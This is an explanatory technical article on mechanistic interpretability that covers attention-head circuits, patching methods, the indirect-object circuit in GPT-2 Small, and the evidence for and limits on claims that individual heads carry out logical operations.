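# Attention-Head Circuits in Language Models and the Claim That Specific Heads Perform Logical Operations

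## Attention heads, circuits and logical operations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. Its distinctive component is the attention head, a unit that adds a weighted combination of information from earlier positions in the text to the current position. Large models contain hundreds or thousands of heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what trained networks compute, look for circuits among them. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) describes such work as starting from one specific behaviour and ending with a small subgraph of heads causally responsible for it. The best-known example is in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, where 26 of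 the 144 heads complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Some researchers go further and claim that individual heads in a circuit perform steps of logic or grammar, such as finding the rule that applies, applying "or", negating a phrase, or making a verb agree with its subject. Whether the evidence supports these claims depends on what a head can compute and on how much "performs a logical operation" implies.

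### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every later component adds its output to the residual stream.

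Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which carry information between positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feed-forward network that transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives the probability of each possible next token. A component that adds to the logit of "true" therefore makes "true" a more likely answer.

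Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds its own term to a running sum, so it makes sense to ask what one head does. But later components read the whole sum, so much of a head's influence may reach the answer only through other heads or MLPs. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues left them out and studied attention-only models of at most two layers.

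### Where a head attends and what it writes

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The score of position $j$, as seen from position $i$, is the dot product $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$ (in practice models also divide it by a constant). The head's output at position $i$ is then

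$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

where $W_O$ is a fourth matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream. The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. Before $W_O$ acts, then, a head's output is a weighted average of values, and most of what follows about logic comes from that fact.

Elhage and colleagues split this equation into two parts. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes when it attends there. The attention weight depends on both the source token, which the head reads from, and the destination token, which it writes to. For a given weight, the head's contribution depends only on the source token. If the attention weights are held fixed at their values from a run, the head becomes a linear function of its input.

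This division of labour causes visible errors. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The query-key part links "keep" to "in" or "at", the value-output part links "keep" to "mind" or "bay", and no part of the head links all three words. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models.

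They also found that, by their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied, raising the probability of whatever tokens they attended to. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model pick pronouns and conjugate verbs. Such a head could be described as applying a grammatical rule or as doing an unusual kind of copying, and the equation gives no reason to prefer either description.

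Attention weights alone can mislead. A head that finds no match often attends heavily to a default token, such as the first in the text. That token's value vector is small, so the head moves almost no information from it.

### Induction heads

The induction head is the standard example of a head whose procedure researchers can write down. It depends on composition, in which an earlier head's output changes what a later head does. An example input is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

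1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, the second "cat", and compares it with keys that contain this shifted information. The best match is "sat". The head attends there, copies "sat" and raises its logit.

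*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) summarises the rule as A B … A → B. The paper identifies induction heads by testing them on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and must raise the probability of that following token. Knowing which words usually go together does not help with random tokens, so success indicates that the head applies the rule whatever A and B are.

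Induction heads are named by analogy with inductive reasoning, because if A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head promotes B when A appears again. Olsson and colleagues proposed that in large models these heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical, for instance when translating word by word. They also proposed that the heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as a model reads more of a text. They rated their evidence for this second claim as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but correlational in large ones. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, later disabled a small number of induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to chance.

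This head follows a general rule with something like variables, which someone inclined to find logic in attention heads will stress. But the head only tests for equality and copies, and a sceptic will emphasize the copying.

### What "performs a logical operation" could mean

On the weakest reading, the claim that a head performs a logical operation means that the head attends to an operator word such as "and", "or" or "not". A causal reading also requires that changing the head's output changes the model's answer. The strongest reading requires the head's output to follow the operation's truth table on every combination of inputs.

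Evidence can support the weaker readings of the claim without settling the demanding one. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) gave models rules such as "A or B implies C" and facts such as "A is true. B is false", and asked for the truth value of C. A correct answer begins with the fact that determines that value. In Gemma-2-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, they found two heads that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant rule. They then used activation patching, which replaced heads' outputs with those from a prompt with the other operator. These two heads were among those whose replacement pushed the model towards the other answer.

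That satisfies the attention reading and the causal reading. It doesn't show whether the head computes the truth table, because the experiment used only prompts with one true fact and one false fact. Hong and colleagues had a good reason to use only these prompts, since no others have a single correct opening under both operators. But AND and OR give different results only on these inputs, and agree when both facts are true or both are false. A head could therefore produce the same results by pointing to the true fact for "or" and the false fact for "and", without ever combining two truth values.

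A head's label can imply more than any of the three readings supports. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "computational operators" for heads that attend to commas between clauses, gather information within a clause, or fetch truth values. The paper leaves open whether the MLPs perform the Boolean step.

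### OR, AND and XOR in one head

A toy attention head illustrates what the truth-table reading requires. It reads two fact tokens, each with value 1 if true and 0 if false. Its query is fixed because it comes from a separate final token that is the same in every prompt. The attention score is 4 for a true fact and 0 for a false one, and the output is the attention-weighted average of the two values. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^0 = 1$, one true fact and one false fact give an output of $54.6 / 55.6 \approx 0.98$. No true facts give 0 and two give 1, so the head computes OR if outputs above 0.5 count as true.

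Swapping the scores makes the head attend to false facts. One true fact then gives $1/55.6 \approx 0.02$, so the head computes AND.

| True facts | OR head | AND head | OR head minus AND head |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| two | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The construction also works for longer lists of facts. When only one of a hundred facts is true, the OR head's output falls to about 0.36, so the scores have to be higher or the cutoff lower. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) proves that a single head can represent AND or OR over many relevant bits, and that it learns the function in essentially one training step if the training signal reveals which bits matter.

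The OR head attends to "true" wherever it occurs and copies it, and nothing in its weights is specific to disjunction. Both "computes OR" and "finds the word 'true' and copies it" accurately describe these weights, and much of the dispute over logical heads is about which description researchers are justified in using.

XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two facts is true, marks a limit. Write $w_j = e^{s_j}$ for the unnormalised weight on token $j$ and $t$ for the cutoff. The output exceeds $t$ when $\sum w_j v_j / \sum w_j > t$. Because the weights are positive, one can multiply through by their sum and rearrange:

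$$\sum_j w_j (v_j - t) > 0$$

With a fixed query, each term depends only on its own token. (Any attention to the query token adds only a constant.) The left side therefore has the form $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two truth values. XOR would need $f_1(1) + f_2(0)$ and $f_1(0) + f_2(1)$ to be positive, while $f_1(0) + f_2(0)$ and $f_1(1) + f_2(1)$ are zero or negative. Both pairs add up to the same total, which cannot be both positive and at most zero, so no choice of scores, values or cutoff can produce XOR.

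*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) shows that one head in this setting can compute the linear threshold functions and no others. These functions test whether a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a cutoff, and they include AND, OR, "A and not B" and majority vote. A language model derived the result, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified it.

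Two heads are enough for XOR, as the last column of the table shows. Parity, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true, extends XOR to longer inputs. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves that $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k + 1$, regardless of vector length or arithmetic precision. The proof generalises the argument above. Multiplying out the $k$ denominators leaves a polynomial in which each term is a product of $k$ factors. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so every term omits at least one of the $k + 1$ bits. The proof then sums the polynomial over all inputs, with a plus sign where the number of ones is even and a minus sign where it is odd. Flipping a term's missing bit reverses the sign but does not change the term, so the sum is zero, which would be impossible if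 the heads computed parity.

The same limit may explain the finding that led Viswanathan and colleagues to study the problem. In a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition, a linear readout recovered parity almost perfectly from the heads' combined output but only weakly from any single head's output, so no one head could be identified as "the parity head."

These theorems hold under conditions that full-sized models do not meet, such as a linear readout. The OR head outputs three different numbers, 0, 0.98 and 1, which an MLP after the head can map to "no", "yes" and "no". In *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, Hsu and Xu (2026) quantify the tradeoff between the number of heads and the complexity of the readout. If a polynomial of degree $D$ reads the output of $H$ heads, computing the parity of $n$ bits requires $D \times H$ to be at least $n$.

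The fixed query matters just as much. If the head writes at the position of the second fact instead, its query carries that fact's truth value, and a single head can compute XOR. Suppose the first fact has value 1 whether it is true or false, and a score of 8 when the two facts differ and 0 when they match. A start token has value 0 and score 4, and the second fact has value 0 and score 0. The output is then about 0.98 when the facts differ and 0.02 when they match. This works because queries and keys can compare two tokens directly, as they do in an induction head. In a deep model, the query at the answer position has usually passed through many layers and may already hold information about the facts. Reporting an XOR head in such a model therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but the report should explain what the query contains and which component turns the head's output into an answer.

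### Two senses of "logical" and three views of heads

Circuit researchers use AND and OR for relations between components as well as for operations in the problem that the model solves. Two heads are in an OR relation if either is enough to produce the answer, and in an AND relation if both are needed. These relations are independent of the operations in the problem. For example, two redundant heads that only copy a name are in an OR relation, even though the task involves no "or".

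There are three main views of what attention heads do in trained models. The first is that particular heads perform identifiable steps of logic or grammar, and that interventions can show which head performs which step. The second, more deflationary view is that heads only match, move and suppress tokens, and that a name such as "decision head" describes the researcher's task better than the head. The third is that the single head is the wrong unit, since a model may spread one function over several heads or pack several functions into one. *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* explores this possibility in a toy model.

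## How interventions isolate a circuit

Supporters of all three views find circuits in much the same way and disagree mainly about how to describe the result. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the shared workflow. Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a metric that measures it. They divide the model into units such as heads and MLPs, then repeatedly intervene on these units to remove whatever the behaviour doesn't need.

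*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) became the template for much of this work. It explains how GPT-2 Small picks "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

### Choosing a task, prompts and a metric

"Mary" is the indirect object of the sentence, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. A simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The answer is a single token, so the logits at the last position show whether the model succeeded. The sentences come from templates, which *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists as one of the task's advantages because researchers can vary names, places and objects in a controlled way. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and 100 first names, each one token long so that positions line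 up across prompts.

Each clean prompt needs a corrupted version that differs in one relevant respect. In a prompt that first mentions Mary and John, changing "John gave a drink to" to "Mary gave a drink to" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John" but keeps the grammar and setting the same. Patching between these two prompts won't detect a component that only encodes that a name should come next, because that is true of both.

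The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A head that raises the logits of all names equally does not change this difference. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49% because many other words could also come next.

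Probability is a worse metric than the logit difference because it can't fall below zero. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that their corruption had already reduced the probability of the right name to 0.03. A head that lowered it further barely changed the measurement, so they missed one of the two heads known to work against the right answer. But the logit difference also rises when an intervention damages the model and makes the wrong answer less likely, so Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise checking the two logits separately.

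### Patching every head

Activation patching takes three runs. Researchers run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations, run it on the corrupted prompt, and then run the corrupted prompt again with one head's output replaced by its stored clean value. If $LD$ is the logit difference, always measured for the clean prompt's answer, the normalised patching score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

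Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 1 in the patched run. The score is $(1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5$, so this head's clean output restores half the gap. A head with no influence scores 0. A negative score means the head's clean output makes the right answer less likely, and a score above 1 means the patch overshoots the clean run. Repeating the third run for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads shows which ones matter.

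Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of an input change into the part that passes through a chosen component and the part that does not. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) credits Vig and colleagues with introducing the technique in 2020. In the invented example, changing the prompt from corrupted to clean raises the logit difference by 6. An increase of 3 passes through the head (the indirect effect), and the other 3 reaches the answer by routes that bypass it (the direct effect).

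The procedure above is denoising, because it puts clean activations into a corrupted run. It tests whether a head's clean output is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the head's normal output is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give different results. For two heads in an AND relation, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. For two heads in an OR relation, denoising detects both, while noising one at a time detects neither.

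A high denoising score doesn't show that a head computed the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising only the neuron restores the answer, because its clean value already reflects the earlier computation. Denoising only the head has no effect, although the circuit can't work without that head. Similarly, a late head in a logic task could score close to 1 by passing on a result that earlier components computed.

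### How the corruption determines what patching finds

Patching traces only the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an indirect-object sentence, each of which exposes different information. Adapted to a clean prompt of the form "Mary and John … John", they are:

| Corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | which name is the answer, and its position |
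| John and Mary … Mary | which name is the answer, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | where the model represents the names themselves |
| Mary and John … Alice | whether a name is repeated at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all components relevant to the task |

Patching can miss important heads, depending on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda looked for the three heads that Wang and colleagues called name movers, which copy the answer to the end of the sentence. When they corrupted only the second "John", by replacing it with "Mary", patching detected one of the three. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones and kept the third, patching detected all three under most of their metrics.

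Some studies corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens, which avoids having to find a matching sentence. Zhang and Nanda suspected that this puts the model in states it never reaches on ordinary text. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When noise was added to the second "John", they split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". In another task, where the model had to complete a range of years with a later year, noise and word replacement identified mostly different heads. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words wherever possible.

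### Tracing connections back from the answer

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so a high score could reflect a long chain of later heads. Path patching isolates a single connection. Wang and colleagues introduced it in this form:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", and store both sets of activations.
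2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's output taken from the other prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what the receiver, such as a later head's query, would now be.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute. The change in logit difference measures the importance of that connection.

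Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer, so their first receiver was the final residual stream. Patching a head's path to this receiver measures its direct effect on the answer, which can pass through MLPs (they recompute in step 2) but not through other heads. Patching three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero), sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads are called name movers. Patching two others, 10.7 and 11.10, sharply raised it, so these negative name movers normally push the output away from the right answer.

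Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". An earlier head can influence a later one through its query, key or value, and path patching can target each separately. They concentrated on the query at the final position because the values seemed only to carry names to copy, and "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect through the query. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

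The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so the researchers patched the heads that feed their values at that position. Two of these heads attend to the first "John", and two attend to the token just after it, as induction heads would. The researchers then patched the keys of these induction heads and found two previous-token heads, which completed the chain.

Wang and colleagues also tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. They took these heads' outputs from prompts with the first two names exchanged, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and patched them into the original run. The right answer to the exchanged prompts is still "Mary", so the clean and corrupted logit differences are almost equal and the normalised score would be useless. The patch nevertheless moved the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John"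 now had the higher logit on average. Patching in outputs from prompts with unrelated names in the original positions only lowered the difference to 2.45. The S-inhibition heads therefore carry two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position, and position has the larger effect. This step can be fairly described either as discarding the repeated name or as attending less to its position.

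Linking these measurements into one explanation assumes that a head's effect stays the same when an earlier head changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this assumption on the connection from an S-inhibition head to a name mover. They measured the effect of replacing the name mover's output with and without changing the S-inhibition head's output. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. They describe the result as exploratory, but it supports treating the two steps as a chain.

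### Reading what a head writes

Path patching shows that a connection matters without showing what information it carries. For heads that act directly on the answer, researchers can use the logit lens. The final matrix of the model contains one vector $u$ for each token in the vocabulary. A head with output $h$ at the last position adds approximately

$$h \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

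to the logit difference. This is only approximate because the model rescales the residual stream before it applies the matrix.

Wang and colleagues found that the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. They also tested copying separately from attention. They took the residual stream at each name's position after the first MLP and applied a name mover's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that position. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they repeated the test on the negative name movers with the sign of the output reversed, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, so these heads suppress the names they attend to.

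The lens is less useful for S-inhibition heads because they act mainly by changing another head's query. Their label is based on attention patterns and the patching experiments.

### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit's 26 heads fall into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where they attend | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | from the token after the first "John" back to "John" | record that "John" came just before |
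| Duplicate-token | 3 | from the second "John" to the first | signal the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 4 | from the second "John" to the token after the first | provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | from the end to the second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | from the end to "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | from the end to "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
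| Backup name mover | 8 | varies | copy the answer if the name movers are missing |

One of the duplicate-token heads and two of the induction heads have more diffuse attention patterns than the rest. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they disabled all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. This was an early sign that removing a head can make it look less important than it is. They suggested that the negative heads might hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the training loss when the model is wrong.

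Role labels can mislead, and the induction heads are an example. The two clearest ones passed the standard test on repeated random tokens, but the token they would copy here, the one after the first "John", is irrelevant to the task. The S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", though Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

### Testing the circuit by removing everything else

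If the circuit explains the behaviour, it should still produce that behaviour when researchers ablate all the other heads. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt, which amounts to noising. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on a head's usual output.

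Mean ablation removes only information that varies across the prompts being averaged. Every indirect-object prompt repeats a name, so averaging over these prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated. "Interpretability in the Wild" instead averages over prompts with three different names, and does so separately for each template so that each position keeps its grammatical role.

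Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the same quantity for the full model. Wang and colleagues defined three tests:

- **Faithfulness** requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. The circuit's logit difference fell short of the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it achieved 87% of the full model's performance.
- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ removed". A circuit that omits a redundant copy of some mechanism can be faithful, but it fails here, because removing the known copy disables the circuit and not the model.
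- **Minimality** requires every head to matter. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ changes the circuit's performance noticeably.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The circuit did less well on completeness. The gap between the circuit and the full model stayed small when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but a search for the worst case found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. The model therefore had ways of doing the task that the circuit did not capture.

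A simpler circuit shows that faithfulness alone proves little. It has only 13 heads because it omits the backup heads, the negative heads and the three more diffuse heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, but it failed the completeness test much more easily.

The 87% also depends on the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left intact. The model could usually still do the task with any one MLP after the first layer removed, but not with all of them removed. The result therefore doesn't show that the 26 heads can do the task alone.

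If the model relies on repetition to identify the name to avoid, as the explanation holds, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time.

Finding this circuit in 2022 took extensive manual work, but the main heads are now easy to recover. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) recovered them with activation patching in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. The three name movers, heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, scored 1.02, 0.32 and 0.11, while 10.7, one of the negative name movers, scored −0.54. Although the measurements agree, Munigety calls 10.7 a backup head, whereas Wang and colleagues classed it as negative.

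### Automated search

Testing connections by hand becomes impractical in larger models. Even GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections from one component's output to another's input, counting queries, keys and values as separate inputs. Researchers have automated the search in three main ways.

Conmy and colleagues developed a greedy pruning algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which starts at the model's output and works backwards. It replaces the activation on each connection with its value from a corrupted prompt, then measures how much this increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting probability distribution and the full model's. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, the algorithm permanently removes the connection. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 connections,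 all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less successful with the indirect-object circuit's negative heads, which it recovered only at very low thresholds.

**Gradient-based attribution.** ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated all the effects together. If $e$ is the activation on a connection and $L$ is the metric, the effect of corrupting that connection is approximately

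$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Each connection's score is the product of how far the activation would move and how quickly the metric changes as it starts to move. Researchers get the activations from two ordinary runs, and the rate of change for every connection from one backward pass, the calculation that also provides gradients in training. They then keep the connections with the largest absolute scores.

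KL divergence from the full model can't serve as the metric here because it is at its minimum on the clean run, so every gradient is zero. With other metrics, Syed and colleagues' method matched the hand-made circuits better overall than ACDC did, even though its estimates correlated only weakly with true patching effects on the task where they checked. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later variant that integrates gradients to make the resulting circuits more faithful, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) surveys other corrections.

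**Learned masks.** Subnetwork probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted to find circuits, gives each component a weight between 0 and 1 that blends its clean and corrupted activations. Training adjusts these weights to preserve the model's predictions while switching off as many components as possible. After training, the method rounds every weight to 0 or 1, and the components with weight 1 form the circuit.

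All three methods require a separate search for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a single policy to prune connections for twelve behaviours, then applied it unchanged to seven new ones. It measured faithfulness as $1 - KL/KL_{\text{cut}}$, where $KL$ is the circuit's divergence from the full model and $KL_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence with every connection cut. Two of the new behaviours were simple syllogisms, such as "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is". The policy's circuits for these scored 0.83 and 0.85 and contained all the components that earlier work had identified. Searching separately for each behaviour still produced smaller circuits with less computation.

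Researchers usually judge these methods by whether they recover circuits that people found by hand. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is imperfect because those circuits probably contain errors. The methods automate only the search for components and connections, so researchers still have to decide whether a given head detects duplicates, moves names or applies a rule.

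## Evidence for heads that carry out steps of a proof

*A Implies B* makes the most detailed case for heads that apply rules. Hong and colleagues asked whether a language model solves a small logic problem in separate steps, merges the steps, or spreads them over all its parameters. In each of three models, the researchers found a few heads that seem to locate the right rule, pass it on, look up the facts and choose the answer, in that order.

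### A problem with two rules

Each problem has two rules, three facts and a question. The full version of the earlier example has the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true. When asked for the truth value of C, the model should write the shortest proof, "A is true. A or B implies C; C True". When a rule's condition is not met, it should answer "undetermined" rather than "false".

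After four or six worked examples, Mistral-7B got about 70% of proofs right and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Both did worse with "and", so the researchers studied them only on "or". Gemma-2-27B was tested on both operators and got 86% right. The difficulty comes mainly from the two-premise rule, since Mistral-7B was right 96% of the time when the question concerned the one-premise rule "D implies E".

Hong and colleagues examined each model just before it wrote the first word of the proof, here "A". Choosing this word requires more unwritten reasoning than choosing any other. When the smaller models failed on the "or" rule, they always got this word wrong, for instance by starting with "B".

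To find the heads involved, the researchers changed only the queried variable, from C to E. This affects every step from query to rule to facts to decision, because the model now needs a different rule and a different fact, and the correct first word changes from "A" to "D". They then patched activations from the changed prompt into the original run and scored each head from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch to the other answer). A small set of heads scored well above the rest. Apart from the first MLP, most MLPs scored below 0.1.

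### Four families of heads in Gemma-2-9B

To find out what these heads do, the researchers patched each head's query and value vectors separately. If patching the query vector changes the answer, where the head attends must depend on the question. If only patching the value vector does, the head attends to the same place whatever the question is, but the information there differs. The researchers used these results to sort 13 heads into four families.

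| Family | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Vector that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19.11, 21.7, 22.5, 23.12 | the queried variable | the conclusion of the matching rule | query |
| Rule-mover | 20.7, 23.6, 24.15 | the final colon | the queried variable | value |
| Fact-processing | 24.5, 25.7, 26.0, 26.12 | the final colon | the relevant fact | query |
| Decision | 28.12, 30.9 | the final colon | the variable that starts the proof | query |

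The evidence is strongest for the rule-locating heads. When the question asks about C, head 19.11 puts over 85% of its attention on the "C" at the end of "A or B implies C". Hong and colleagues tested this role by swapping the positions of the two rules, which doesn't change the correct answer. They then patched only the keys in the rules section, so that a head searching for C would find it at the other rule's position. The largest effects came from keys used by heads 17.9, 19.11, 22.5 and 23.12, three of which are rule-locating heads. Each key in this model serves two heads, so the patch can't isolate a single head, but it shows that the answer depends on this search. The search requires no logic, because the "C" in the question and the "C" in the rule are the same token.

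The rule-mover heads act at the final colon, where the model is about to answer. Head 23.6 gives about half its attention to the queried variable, roughly five times as much as to any other position. Patching its value vector has a strong effect, while patching its query or key does not. This is good evidence that the head performs a fixed transfer, moving whatever earlier heads have stored at the question to the position where the answer forms.

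Head 26.12, a fact-processing head, puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence that states the right fact. Head 30.9, a decision head, puts about 80% on the right variable in problems the model solves. The 80% figure would be more informative if compared with the same measurement on problems the model gets wrong, since any head that copies the answer must attend to it. The researchers leave error analysis to future work.

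Most of these percentages are shares of the attention that a head gives to the new problem, excluding the worked examples. A head could therefore score highly while giving most of its attention elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is "mostly at the level of attention patterns". They did not read out what the heads write, whereas Wang and colleagues did so for the name movers in GPT-2 Small.

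### Running the circuit alone

Hong and colleagues next tested whether the 13 heads together are enough. They let these heads run normally on the original prompt and froze every other head at its output for the changed question. They did not freeze the MLPs. They then divided the resulting logit difference between "A" and "D" by the full model's.

Freezing every head gives a ratio of −1.0. Information from the question can reach the final colon only through attention heads, so freezing them all makes the model answer the changed question. It then prefers "D" to "A" as strongly as it normally prefers "A" to "D". A ratio of 0 would mean no preference between the two. The researchers ran the same test on Mistral-7B, where the circuit has 14 heads, one of which belongs to two families.

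| Heads that run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| the whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| all but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| all but the rule-mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| all but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| all but the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The whole circuit recovers 94% of the normal logit difference in Gemma-2-9B. Hong and colleagues conclude that every family of heads is critical, because removing any one makes the circuit's effect "almost trivial". That is true of the rule-locating and decision heads, but it overstates the result for the fact-processing heads. Without them, the ratio to the normal logit difference is 0.17, so Gemma-2-9B still slightly prefers the right answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is full performance, 0.17 is $(0.17 + 1)/2$, or about 58%, of the way to the top.

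The test is also limited as evidence for claims about logic because it compares "A" with "D", which belong to different rules. A circuit that found the right rule but couldn't tell whether A or B was true could still do well.

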